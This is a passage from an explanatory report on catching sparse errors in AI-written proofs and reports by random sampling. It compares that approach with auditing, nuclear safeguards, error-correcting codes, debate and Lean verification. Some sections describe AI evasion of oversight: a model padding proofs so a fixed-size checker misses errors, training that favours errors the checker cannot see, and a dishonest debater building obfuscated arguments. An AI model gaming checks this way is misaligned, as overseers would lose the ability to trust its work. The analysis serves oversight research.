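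Some of the ten results also have support that doesn't depend on which steps the reviewers read. Sienicki and Sienicki cite later work by Song that proves stronger versions of the results in chapter 7. If the definitions and assumptions match, these stronger theorems imply OpenAI's. Zhou independently found a counterexample to the conjecture that OpenAI had disproved in chapter 4, so the conjecture would still be false if OpenAI's proof had a flaw. However, Zhou's work does not establish the infinite family of counterexamples that OpenAI also claimed.

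### Eleven defects in a published proof

Serious defects can also survive publication in a journal. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) checked a proof that *Communications in Mathematical Physics* published in 2025. The proof was computer-assisted, not AI-written, and depends on inequalities that a program is supposed to establish. Zheng found 11 defects that affected the proof, as well as ordinary misprints. Because of these defects, the published calculation does not prove the theorem, though they don't show that the theorem is false.

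Several of the defects are small. A printed equation has two signs reversed. One line of code leaves out an exponential factor inside an integral, which makes the result too small to be the upper bound the proof needs. The program also never calculates two blocks of terms that the paper describes as calculated.

Zheng also recorded where each of the 11 defects occurred. Six were only in the code, so a sample of the article's text could not have included them. The other five were in the article, and two of those were also in the code.

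As a rough illustration, if the article and code together had 400 segments and each defect was in a different one, a random sample of 40 segments would include at least one defect 69% of the time. If the article alone had 400 segments, five of them defective, a sample of 40 would include at least one defect 41% of the time. A checker who read every line of the code might still miss the two absent blocks, because they would have to compare the code with the article to notice that anything was missing.

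The referees had the text of the printed article, but its five defects still reached publication. Their reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the referees checked those passages and missed the defects or never examined the passages closely. Zheng found no published correction as of 13 August 2026.

Zheng used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to compare formulas with code, among other tasks, but did not treat its answers as evidence. Each reported defect had to match a specific place in the source, and numerical defects also had to pass an exact calculation that others can repeat. This guards against false alarms like the one in chapter 6 of OpenAI's manuscript.

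Partial audits have found errors in other computer-assisted proofs. Zheng cites Schmidt's 1982 audit, which covered part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem and found mishandled cases. But neither audit shows how many defects a typical proof contains. Zheng chose a proof that was important to a larger argument about fluid equations and small enough to examine closely.

### Faulty references

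Invented references are easier to recognise than wrong steps in a proof, because a reader can check whether the cited article exists. The main difficulty is knowing which reference to check.

In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom with 31 references. Retraction Watch reports that at least nine of them cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the editorial on 12 November because the editors' explanations had not resolved its concerns. Invented references can be a sign of AI writing, but they don't prove the editors used AI.

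A reader who checked three random references in this editorial would have had a 66% chance of finding a faulty one:

1 − C(22, 3)/C(31, 3) = 1 − 1,540/4,495 ≈ 0.66

Eight checks would have raised the chance to 96%. But if a report has 50 references and one is invented, three checks have a 6% chance of finding it and eight have a 16% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes 48 checks. The invented reference could still be decisive if it is the only support for the report's main recommendation.

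This difference affects which cases become public. If each reader independently checks three random references, it takes one or two readers on average to catch an editorial like this one, but about 17 to catch a single invented reference among 50. Retractions probably overrepresent papers with many bad references, because papers with just one are more likely to go unnoticed, especially if few people read them.

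Retraction also depends on whether a journal investigates after someone notices a problem. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* investigated a paper with references that did not exist and found that the author had used generative AI to identify and understand sources and had not verified the references. It then retracted the paper. A journal that did not investigate would leave no such record.

Counting sparse errors reliably requires checking everything, as Luo and colleagues did with the claims in their investment memos. For references, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in the PubMed index, using AI to separate invented references from differences in formatting. Retraction Watch gives their results as the share of papers that cited at least one nonexistent paper:

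| Publication date | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Spot checks would find these papers very slowly. Suppose that each affected paper from early 2026 had one invented reference among 50, and a reader checked three random references in each of many randomly chosen papers. The reader would go through about 4,600 papers, and nearly 14,000 references, for each invented reference found.

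## How sampling is used in auditing, safeguards and training

Financial auditors, food inspectors and nuclear inspectors all use random samples to look for rare defects, usually because a full check would cost too much. Spot checks would be a slow way to find one invented reference among thousands of papers, but sampling works for these professions because they can say how many defects would matter. A company's accounts can contain a few wrong entries and still be reliable enough for investors, and one missing gram of plutonium is not enough to build a bomb.

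### Plans that tolerate some defects

Large companies keep too many records for an auditor to examine them all. Kato and Nakagawa (2026), in *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees*, describe the auditor's goal as reasonable rather than absolute assurance. The auditor chooses a tolerable deviation rate, the largest acceptable share of faulty items, and tests whether the true share is higher. In discovery sampling, the auditor expects to find no faulty items and draws enough that the sample would probably include one if the share of faulty items had reached a chosen limit.

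Suppose an auditor is auditing 5,000 payments of similar size and would object if 100 of them, or 2%, were wrong. By the sample-size formula given earlier, if 100 are wrong, a random sample of 147 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one payment were wrong, the auditor would have to check 4,750 to have the same chance of finding it.

Auditors can often use smaller samples because they have other evidence. *Audit Sampling*, a textbook on statistical auditing, explains this with the audit risk model, which multiplies three risks to get the risk of a wrong opinion. Inherent risk is the risk that a serious misstatement arises, control risk is the risk that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too. An auditor who wants an overall risk of 5% and puts the inherent and control risks at 60% each can accept a detection risk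 of 13.9%, which is 0.05/(0.6 × 0.6). That reduces the sample of payments from 147 to 97.

The textbook warns that the formula is a practical tool and not a proper model of risk. The formula also saves little work for someone looking for a single error. Raising the detection risk from 5% to 13.9% reduces the number of steps a reader has to check in the 400-step proof only from 380 to 345.

If the first sample doesn't settle the question, auditors can draw more items. Kato and Nakagawa derive stopping rules that limit the chance of a wrong decision, though an auditor who never reaches a stopping point ends up checking every item. Sampling this way saves work because auditors can tolerate a certain rate of faulty items. An auditor who could tolerate none would lose nearly all of that saving.

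The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) plans its samples with the binomial formula 1 − (1 − v)^n, which gives the chance that n samples include at least one violation when a share v of the food supply violates a standard. For a 95% chance, FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* lists 29 samples if 10% of the supply is in violation, 300 if 1% is, and 2,995 if 0.1% is. These numbers are practical for a very large food supply because its size doesn't affect them. But if a supply of 100,000 items contains only one violation, inspectors need 95,000 samples for the same chance, even if they never test the same item twice.

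Surveys for contamination on surfaces work in a similar way. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how surveyors should divide the surfaces into equal cells, each the area that one swab or wipe covers. For example, a building with 100 square metres of surface has 10,000 cells measuring 10 by 10 centimetres. If 1% of them are contaminated, 294 random swabs have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

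If all 294 swabs are clean, the surveyors can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the cells are acceptable. Up to 99 cells, or almost a square metre, could still be contaminated. That may be tolerable for a substance that is harmful only over a large area, but not for one that is dangerous in a single spot. The calculation assumes that a swab always detects contamination in the cell it covers.

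### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures a sample of the items a plant's operator has declared and looks for any that contain less material than declared. The sample size depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA (2022) defines in its *Safeguards Glossary* as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

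*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives a synthetic but realistic example of an enrichment plant with 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kg, so an operator who takes that much from these cylinders must falsify at least two. If a measurement always exposes a large shortage, inspectors need to measure 388 of the 500 cylinders for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two. They need to measure 147 for a 50% chance, which the IAEA's glossary uses as an example of a target for fresh reactor fuel.

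An operator could also take a little from every cylinder, too little for a crude instrument to detect. The plan in the example therefore combines 25 rough measurements, 12 better ones and seven very precise ones. The paper's formulas give these 44 measurements about a 93% chance of detecting a theft spread evenly over all 500 cylinders. If the operator takes 37.5 kg from each of two cylinders, the chance is only about 17%, because the inspectors will probably measure neither.

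Inspectors have to consider the theft they are least likely to detect. Bevill and colleagues found that the operator's best option was to take 59.8 kg from a single enriched cylinder and the rest from the plant's depleted uranium. The chance of detection is then 11.2%. Most of this comes from the 8.8% chance that the inspectors measure that enriched cylinder, which is equal to the sampling fraction (44/500).

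The IAEA's plans also assume that all items in a group contain the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines the case where contents vary and an operator empties as few items as possible, which means inspectors can't know exactly how many falsified items to plan for. The IAEA's use of an approximate formula for the sample size matters less. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the formula gives at most three more samples than the exact calculation in all relevant cases.

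The table compares plans that aim for a 95% chance of detection. It assumes that the inspectors recognise every defect they examine.

| Inspection | Items | Defects to detect | Sample needed | Sample needed for one defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | 5,000 payments | 100 | 147 | 4,750 |
| Surface contamination | 10,000 cells | 100 | 294 | 9,500 |
| Depleted uranium | 700 cylinders | 4 | 369 | 665 |
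| Enriched uranium | 500 cylinders | 2 | 388 | 475 |

The audit and contamination samples cover about 3% of the items because the inspectors can ignore small numbers of defects. The safeguards samples cover more than half because a few cylinders hold enough material for a weapon. To plan for a single defect, inspectors would have to sample 95% of the items in every case. The IAEA can accept a lower chance of detection partly because it also uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved or opened the material.

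### Why quality control rejected fixed percentages

*Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on statistical quality control, describes a once-common practice of inspecting 5%, 10% or 20% of each lot (a batch submitted for inspection). Manufacturers often accepted a lot only if the sample contained no defects. They mistakenly believed that inspecting a constant percentage gave constant protection, as do people who always check a tenth of an AI output.

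The table shows how often a lot with 4% defective items would pass such an inspection. The textbook gives the figures for 10% samples, and the last column shows the results for a sample of 20 items from every lot.

| Items in the lot | Size of a 10% sample | Chance of passing with a 10% sample | Chance of passing with a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 81% | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% | 40% |
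| 200 | 20 | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.35% | 44% |

If inspectors sample 10% of each lot, a lot of 50 items is 60 times as likely to pass as a lot of 1,000 of the same quality. If they instead sample 20 items from every lot, the chance of passing hardly changes with lot size. The textbook concludes that the absolute size of the sample matters much more than the fraction of the lot it covers.

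Checking a fixed percentage also lets the producer influence the result by choosing the lot size. According to the textbook, a manufacturer with 4% defective goods would much rather submit them in lots of 50 than in lots of 1,000. Someone submitting AI-written text could do the same. If a 2,000-claim report has 20 false claims, a 10% check of the whole report finds at least one about 88% of the time, and the reader can reject all of it. The producer could instead submit 20 chapters of 100 claims, each with one false claim, for the reader to accept or reject separately. A 10% check of each chapter covers the same total number of claims, but each chapter has a 90% chance of passing, so on average 18 of the 20 get through.

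Even a well-designed plan may do little to improve the quality of accepted lots. The textbook describes a factory that checked five items from each lot of 50, when an average of 4% of items were defective. The plan rejected 18.5% of the lots, but 3.6% of the items in the accepted lots were still defective. The uninspected items in the rejected lots were not much worse, so which lots the factory sent back depended largely on luck.

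Sampling a fixed number of items instead of a fixed percentage solves the problem these writers were concerned with, a steady rate of defects in lots of different sizes. It doesn't help a reader looking for one wrong step in a proof, because a fixed number of checks covers a smaller share of a longer proof. The textbook also calls it an illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot.

### Exposing an unreliable producer

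A check that is too small to certify one output can still reveal a problem with the system that wrote it. Suppose every proof from an AI system has one bad step, and a perfect checker reads a random tenth of the steps in each proof. Each check has a 10% chance of finding the error, so the chance of finding at least one error in m proofs is 1 − 0.9^m. After 29 proofs, that chance is about 95%, which is why the food inspection table gives 29 for a violation rate of 10%.

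If only 5% of the proofs have a bad step, the chance per proof falls to 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The checker must then sample 598 proofs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the same number that FSIS gives for a violation rate of 0.5%. If sensitivity is 70%, the number rises to 855.

If a perfect checker finds no errors in 598 of a system's proofs, then fewer than 5% of the system's proofs are flawed, at 95% confidence. This assumes that every flawed proof has at least one bad step within the text and that the system stayed the same throughout.

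The same result is very weak evidence about any particular proof, since finding no flaw in a tenth of a proof lowers the chance that it is flawed only from 5% to about 4.5%. If the system's true rate of flawed proofs is 5%, about 30 of the 598 proofs would be flawed, and the checks would find three of them on average.

When errors are this sparse, reading fewer proofs in full is a faster way to test the system than sampling many lightly. At five minutes a step, checking a tenth of the steps in each of 598 proofs takes about 2,000 hours. Reading 59 random proofs in full takes slightly less time, gives the same 95% chance of finding a flawed proof if 5% are flawed, and leaves 59 proofs completely checked. If every proof were flawed, reading one in full would reveal the problem in 33 hours, compared with 97 hours for checking a tenth of the steps in each of 29 proofs.

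Light sampling is much better at finding breakdowns. The system described earlier loses access to its sources in 5% of its reports and then invents a third of the claims in them. Ten random claims from a broken report will almost always include an invented one. A reader who checks ten random claims in each of 60 reports makes 600 checks and has a 95% chance of catching at least one breakdown. Reading reports in full would take 17,700 checks for the same chance, because the reader would need 59 reports of 300 claims each.

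### Deterrence

Inspection can also prevent errors by making it risky to introduce them. Bevill and colleagues note that the IAEA's objectives include deterring the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". A low chance of detection may be enough to deter if the penalty is severe.

Suppose someone can gain G by hiding one false segment in an output, and inspectors check a random fraction f of it. With probability 1 − f, nobody finds the false segment and the cheat keeps G. With probability f, the inspectors find it, and the cheat forfeits G and pays a penalty L. The expected profit is:

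(1 − f)G − fL

Cheating is unprofitable when the penalty L exceeds G(1 − f)/f, where G is the gain from cheating and f is the chance of detection. If inspectors check 1% of the output, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If they check 10%, it must be more than nine times the gain, and if they check half, more than the gain itself. For the enrichment plant, where the chance of detection is 11.2%, the penalty must exceed about eight times the operator's gain from the material.

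A cheat who needs several false segments is easier to deter. If three claims in a 300-claim report are false, a 10% check has a 27% chance of finding at least one, so a penalty of 2.7 times the gain is enough. Deterrence is weaker when the checker misses some of the false segments it inspects. If there is one false segment and the checker detects 70% of those it inspects, a 10% check has a 7% chance of catching it, and the penalty must exceed 13 times the gain.

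All of this assumes that the producer knows the segment is false and can choose to leave it out. The producer must also know about the inspections, care about the penalty, and compare the expected penalty with the gain. A desperate producer may include the segment even when the expected penalty is larger than the gain, and a cautious one may leave it out even when the penalty is smaller. The producer must be unable to predict which segments the inspectors will check, and the inspectors must be able to impose the penalty, so it can't exceed what the producer has to lose.

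An AI model that makes an honest mistake doesn't meet the first condition, because it can't choose to leave out a sign error it hasn't noticed. The penalty may still influence the company that runs the model, since the company decides how much to spend on checking. With a 10% chance of inspection and a penalty of nine times the gain, G, each error costs the company an average of 0.1 × (G + 9G), or G. A review that lowered the chance of an error from 20% to 10% would therefore be worth up to a tenth of G to the company.

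False alarms weaken deterrence because inspectors sometimes penalize honest producers too. If an inspection wrongly accuses a third of honest producers, producers can no longer reliably avoid the penalty by being honest. Inspectors would have to confirm each reported error before acting on it, as they would before rejecting a proof.

### Training on sampled checks

Developers can set rewards and penalties directly when they train a model with reinforcement learning. Suppose a checker reads 40 random steps of each 400-step proof, and the model receives a reward of 1 if all 40 are correct and 0 otherwise. With a perfect checker, a flawless proof always earns 1. A proof with one bad step earns 1 nine times out of ten, so its average reward is 0.9. The average is 0.73 with three bad steps and 0.34 with ten.

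Proofs with fewer errors therefore receive more reward on average, even though nobody has read a whole proof. This is one of the strongest arguments for random inspection. Because training adjusts a model over many attempts, a small advantage for better proofs can add up, which it can't for a reader judging only one proof.

The training signal is weak, however. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If one of eight attempts is flawless and the other seven each have one bad step, all eight pass inspection 48% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. When one flawed attempt fails and the rest pass, training reinforces six flawed attempts as strongly as the flawless one.

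False alarms make the difference in reward smaller and harder to detect. The table uses the false-alarm rate of 1% per correct step from the earlier example. The last column shows roughly how many proofs of each kind are needed for the difference in average reward to be twice its standard error, a measure of how much the difference varies by chance.

| Checker | Average reward for a flawless proof | Average reward with one bad step | Difference | Proofs of each kind needed |
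|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 70% sensitivity, no false alarms | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 54 |
| 100% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 410 |
| 70% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 840 |

False alarms increase the number of proofs needed here more than missed errors do. A checker with 70% sensitivity and no false alarms needs about one and a half times as many proofs as a perfect checker. A checker with perfect sensitivity but a 1% false-alarm rate needs more than 11 times as many, because a third of the flawless proofs fail by chance.

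Increasing the penalty doesn't solve this problem. If a failed proof scores −9 instead of 0, the average reward for a proof with one bad step drops from 0.9 to 0, so the difference from a flawless proof grows from 0.1 to 1. But the random variation in the rewards also becomes ten times as large, so it takes just as many proofs to detect the difference. Each false alarm also lowers a correct proof's score by ten points instead of one.

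The rule for setting the sample size can also create bad incentives. If the checker always reads 40 steps, a model can halve the risk of being caught by padding a 400-step proof with 400 trivial steps. The average reward for a proof with one bad step then rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Checking a fixed percentage removes this incentive, though the checker has to read 80 steps of the padded proof. When each proof has at most one error, a fixed percentage is better for training than the fixed number that quality-control writers preferred.

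A more serious difficulty is that the two ways of missing an error affect training differently. If an error is missed because it wasn't sampled, other samples will include errors of the same kind, so that kind of error still lowers the average reward. If the checker never recognises that kind of error, it doesn't lower the reward at all, however large the sample. Training will gradually reduce the errors that the checker recognises and leave the others in place. It may even make the others more common if they help the model reach a convincing conclusion. The checker's measured sensitivity would then fall during training even though the checker hadn't changed.

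### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a weak average signal is good enough depends on how much harm a single error can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

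He argues that in such a setting developers can train on the cases that actually arise, without having to anticipate every dangerous one. The system may perform badly for a while on a new kind of problem, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. The remaining difficulty is finding a good objective to train on. The approach requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, since either could make later correction impossible.

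Christiano also gives a formal version. The system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as people want, should grow no faster than ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can change the total value achieved, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given case. If the number of decisions quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the permitted shortfall per decision halves. The limit is useful only when ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

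Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems, in which the error being minimised is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't meet that condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly, but he gives an informal argument, not a proof.

Sampling adds to the delay because developers can't correct an error that nobody has found. If each flawed output has one bad segment and a perfect checker reads a random tenth of each output, nine flawed outputs get through on average before the checker catches one. This average doesn't depend on how often the system makes mistakes, but if only 5% of outputs are flawed, the first detection takes about 200 outputs on average. In general, the number of flawed outputs missed is (1 − f)/f, where f is the fraction of each output the checker reads. The same ratio sets the penalty needed for deterrence.

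Nine undetected mistakes in routine meeting summaries might waste a few hours, which a developer could reasonably accept in return for learning how to improve the system. Partial checks suit this work for the same reason they suited the scoring in *LongEval*, where small misses hardly changed the overall comparison. But nine undetected drug doses ten times too high could kill nine patients. Retraining the model afterwards would protect later patients, but the hospital would need to know about each error before anyone acted on it.

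How much an error matters depends on who uses the output. A developer who collects thousands of AI-written proofs as training data can tolerate a few false ones, but a mathematician who plans to spend a year building on one of them needs that proof to be correct. Christiano treats preventing catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem and says he doesn't know quite how to formulate it.

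He also warns that low stakes in each decision don't guarantee overall safety. A society might have so many safeguards that no single decision could do much harm, and still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Random inspection would give little protection, because inspectors could examine any number of those changes and see nothing wrong.

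## Methods that check every step or make errors easy to hit

However a reader chooses which n of N segments to check, the guaranteed chance of finding a single error is at most n/N. This limit applies when the error affects only one segment, nobody can tell the reader where it is, and checking every segment would take too much work. An error-correcting code removes the first condition by spreading the error over many segments, debate removes the second by giving a rival a reason to point out the error, and proof-checking software removes the third by making it practical to check every step.

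### Spreading one error over many segments

An error-correcting code adds redundant data to a message so that the receiver can detect or repair damage. Two points determine a straight line, so a sender can encode two numbers as the heights of a line at 800 places. If one of the numbers changes, the new line meets the original at no more than one place, so at least 799 of the 800 heights change.

The same idea works for 400 numbers, with a polynomial of degree at most 399 in place of the line. The sender calculates its values at 800 places, using arithmetic modulo a prime such as 809 to keep the numbers small. Two different polynomials of this degree agree in at most 399 places, so changing one of the 400 numbers changes at least 401 of the 800 values. A receiver who knows what the values should be and checks five at random will notice the change with probability at least 1 − 0.5^5, or about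 97%.

The number of checks needed depends only on the share of segments that an error spoils, so the figures in the table apply to outputs of any length.

| Share of segments that any error spoils | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 25% | 11 | 25 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |

The reader of an AI-written proof, however, doesn't know what the values should be. If step 217 is wrong, encoding the proof produces a valid encoding of a wrong proof. It differs from the encoding of the correct proof in half its places, but a reader who has never seen the correct proof can't compare the two.

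### Probabilistically checkable proofs

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) solves this problem by spreading out the broken rule as well as the text. Suppose that for each step i of a formal 400-step proof, a computer can calculate a number c_i that is zero exactly when the step is valid. The checker picks a random number r and considers the sum:

c_1 r + c_2 r² + … + c_400 r^400

If every step is valid, the sum is zero for every r. If any step is invalid, the sum is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 400, which can equal zero for at most 400 values of r. With arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 40,000, a single random r therefore exposes the invalid step at least 99% of the time.

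Calculating the sum still requires all 400 numbers. In a PCP, the author of the proof supplies the intermediate results, encoded as polynomials, and the checker tests at a few random places whether they are consistent with one another. The checker must also test whether the author's numbers are close to the values of some low-degree polynomial, because a dishonest author could submit numbers that don't encode anything.

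Arora and Safra, and Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, proved the PCP theorem in 1992. It covers every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One of these is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. In symbols, the theorem is NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]. For an input of length n, the checker uses a number of random bits proportional to log n and reads a fixed number of bits from a proof of polynomial length, with these guarantees:

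- If the answer is yes, there is a proof that the checker always accepts.
- If the answer is no, the checker rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

If the test is repeated k times with fresh, independent random bits, the checker accepts a false statement with probability at most 1/2^k. This bound is about 0.8% after seven runs and less than one in a million after 20. Each run reads the same number of bits however long the proof is.

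To use a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), someone must first write out a complete formal proof and then convert it into a longer text that people can't read. Anyone who has the formal proof can usually check every step with ordinary software instead, so a PCP is most useful when the checker has far less computing power than the author. Passing the test is evidence that a valid formal proof of the statement exists, not that the argument in a published article is sound.

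### Checking stored files

Cloud storage is a simpler case, because the owner of a file once had the correct data. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese et al., 2007) describes how the owner can test whether a server still has the file without downloading it. Before uploading, the owner calculates a short tag for each block of the file. Later, the owner names some random blocks, and the server must return a short response that it can calculate only from those blocks and their tags.

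If the server has lost 1% of a file's blocks, a challenge covering 300 blocks detects the loss with 95% probability, and one covering 460 detects it with 99% probability, however large the file is. Apart from rounding, these are the sample sizes food inspectors use for a 1% violation rate.

Random checks are unlikely to find a single lost block. In a file of a million blocks, a set of 460 checks has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of finding it. If that block holds the key to an encrypted archive, the owner loses the whole archive.

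Juels and Kaliski addressed this in 2007 with proofs of retrievability, in which the owner encodes the file before uploading it. Suppose an ideal code extends the million blocks to 1,020,000, any million of which are enough to rebuild the file. Losing a single block then does no harm. The file is destroyed only if the server loses at least 20,001 blocks, nearly 2% of the total, and 300 random checks would expose a loss of that size 99.7% of the time. The method requires 2% more storage and the computation to encode the file.

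Encoding a huge file in one piece is slow, so Juels and Kaliski encoded it in smaller chunks. But a server that knew which blocks belonged to the same chunk could delete just enough of them to ruin it. Juels and Kaliski therefore encrypted the blocks and shuffled their order so that a dishonest server could not target a particular chunk.

### Why prose has no such encoding

If an AI system writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign at step 50 of a 400-step prose proof, the other 399 steps can read exactly the same. A prose proof doesn't have to be written so that one wrong step conflicts with half the others. When an author does repeat a claim, as when an abstract restates a theorem, the error is usually copied too.

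Encoding a research report would not help either. A code protects text from changes made after encoding, but a false drug dose is already false when the AI system writes it. No rule of logic connects the dose to the other 299 claims, so a reader has to check it against a source.

Tables of figures are a partial exception. A wrong entry in a company's accounts can be inconsistent with its row and column totals, which gives a reader two more places to notice the error. This works only if the author took the totals from somewhere else, because totals that an AI system calculates from its own wrong entry will agree with it.

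### A rival who points to the flaw

A reader can also exceed the n/N limit if someone shows them where to look. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and rewarding the winner. If one system defends the 400-step proof, the other can win by naming a wrong step. The judge then spends five minutes checking that step instead of 33 hours checking the whole proof.

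"AI Safety via Debate" argues that when two AIs debate before a judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the defender of a false conclusion breaks it down into smaller claims, at least one of them must be false, and the rival can challenge that one. The defender then has to break that claim down, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. If each exchange halves the disputed part, nine exchanges reduce 400 steps to one. The judge examines only one path through the argument, but the defender can't know in advance which path the rival will choose.

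In theory, a judge with polynomial time who hears a single unopposed answer can settle questions in NP. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters with opposing answers chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

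If a proof has one bad step, the chance of catching it is the chance that the rival names that step multiplied by the chance that the judge then recognizes the error. If these are 80% and 70%, the chance of catching it is 56%. The same judge reading 40 random steps of a 400-step proof would have a 7% chance. A rival can also point out a missing case, which no sample of the existing steps would contain.

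The original theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. The judge still rules on only a few steps, however long the task is. These versions assume that the honest debater can carry out the task step by step and so can see where the opponent goes wrong.

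In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater presents a long, flawed argument constructed so that neither side can find the flaw. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from a counterexample, without knowing which step fails. If the rules require the honest debater to name a step, a random guess among 400 steps has a 0.25% chance of being right, which is the n/N limit again with n = 1. The judge can't accept a complaint that some step must be wrong, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a correct proof.

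*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds with a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose an estimate to dispute. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't tell which estimates are wrong, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

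One of these assumptions is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims must not change the verdict on the main claim. A long proof seems unlikely to satisfy this assumption. Suppose the estimator knows that one of 400 steps is wrong but not which, and gives each step a 99.75% probability of being correct. If these estimates are treated as independent, the whole proof has a 37% chance of being correct. Raising each estimate by 0.25 percentage points increases that chance to 100%. The reply therefore seems to work better for arguments with several lines of support than for those that a single wrong step can invalidate.

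Evidence on how debate works in practice is still limited. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI overseer would succeed against a stronger system in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points (Elo is a rating scale from chess), the estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. Even in debate, the overseer would fail too often to certify a proof.

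A debate also needs a rival who can locate errors, and AI models have improved at this. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 find the first wrong step in each olympiad-style proof or declare the proof correct. When the model simply judged the proof, it was exactly right on 72.3% of 350 problems. Their system raised this to 81.4%. On 200 university-level problems, it raised the rate from 75% to 84.5%.

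FaithSieve divides each step into smaller inferences, has the model rate how suspicious each one is, and starts from the earliest suspicious one. It then tries to confirm or refute the selected inferences, partly by translating them into the proof-checking language Lean. Wang and colleagues didn't translate every inference because Lean checks required too many resources. An error could therefore be missed if the model rated the inference containing it as not suspicious.

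### Checking every step by machine

Software can check every step of a proof written in a suitable form. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written strictly this way.

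Lean makes such proofs practical. A person or an AI system writes the proof as a program, and a component called the kernel checks every inference in it. In the sampling terms, n equals N, and s is 1 for any broken rule unless the kernel has a fault. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", so a complete proof can't contain it. A complete proof that passes the kernel's check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

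OpenAI reported that its model had used Lean to formalise the argument for each of the ten results it announced in August 2026. In the October release, only about 42% of the main results had a formalisation. A company representative gave a slightly different figure, saying that about half of the results came out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg, which cited Retraction Watch. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 number theory manuscripts and found only one Lean-verified result, so coverage may be lower in some fields.

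Mathematicians have treated the lack of Lean verification for some proofs as the main risk. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland worries about serious errors in these proofs. Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI will record corrections as new versions and keep the earlier ones public. OpenAI also plans to add more formalisations.

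### What formalisation found in a published proof

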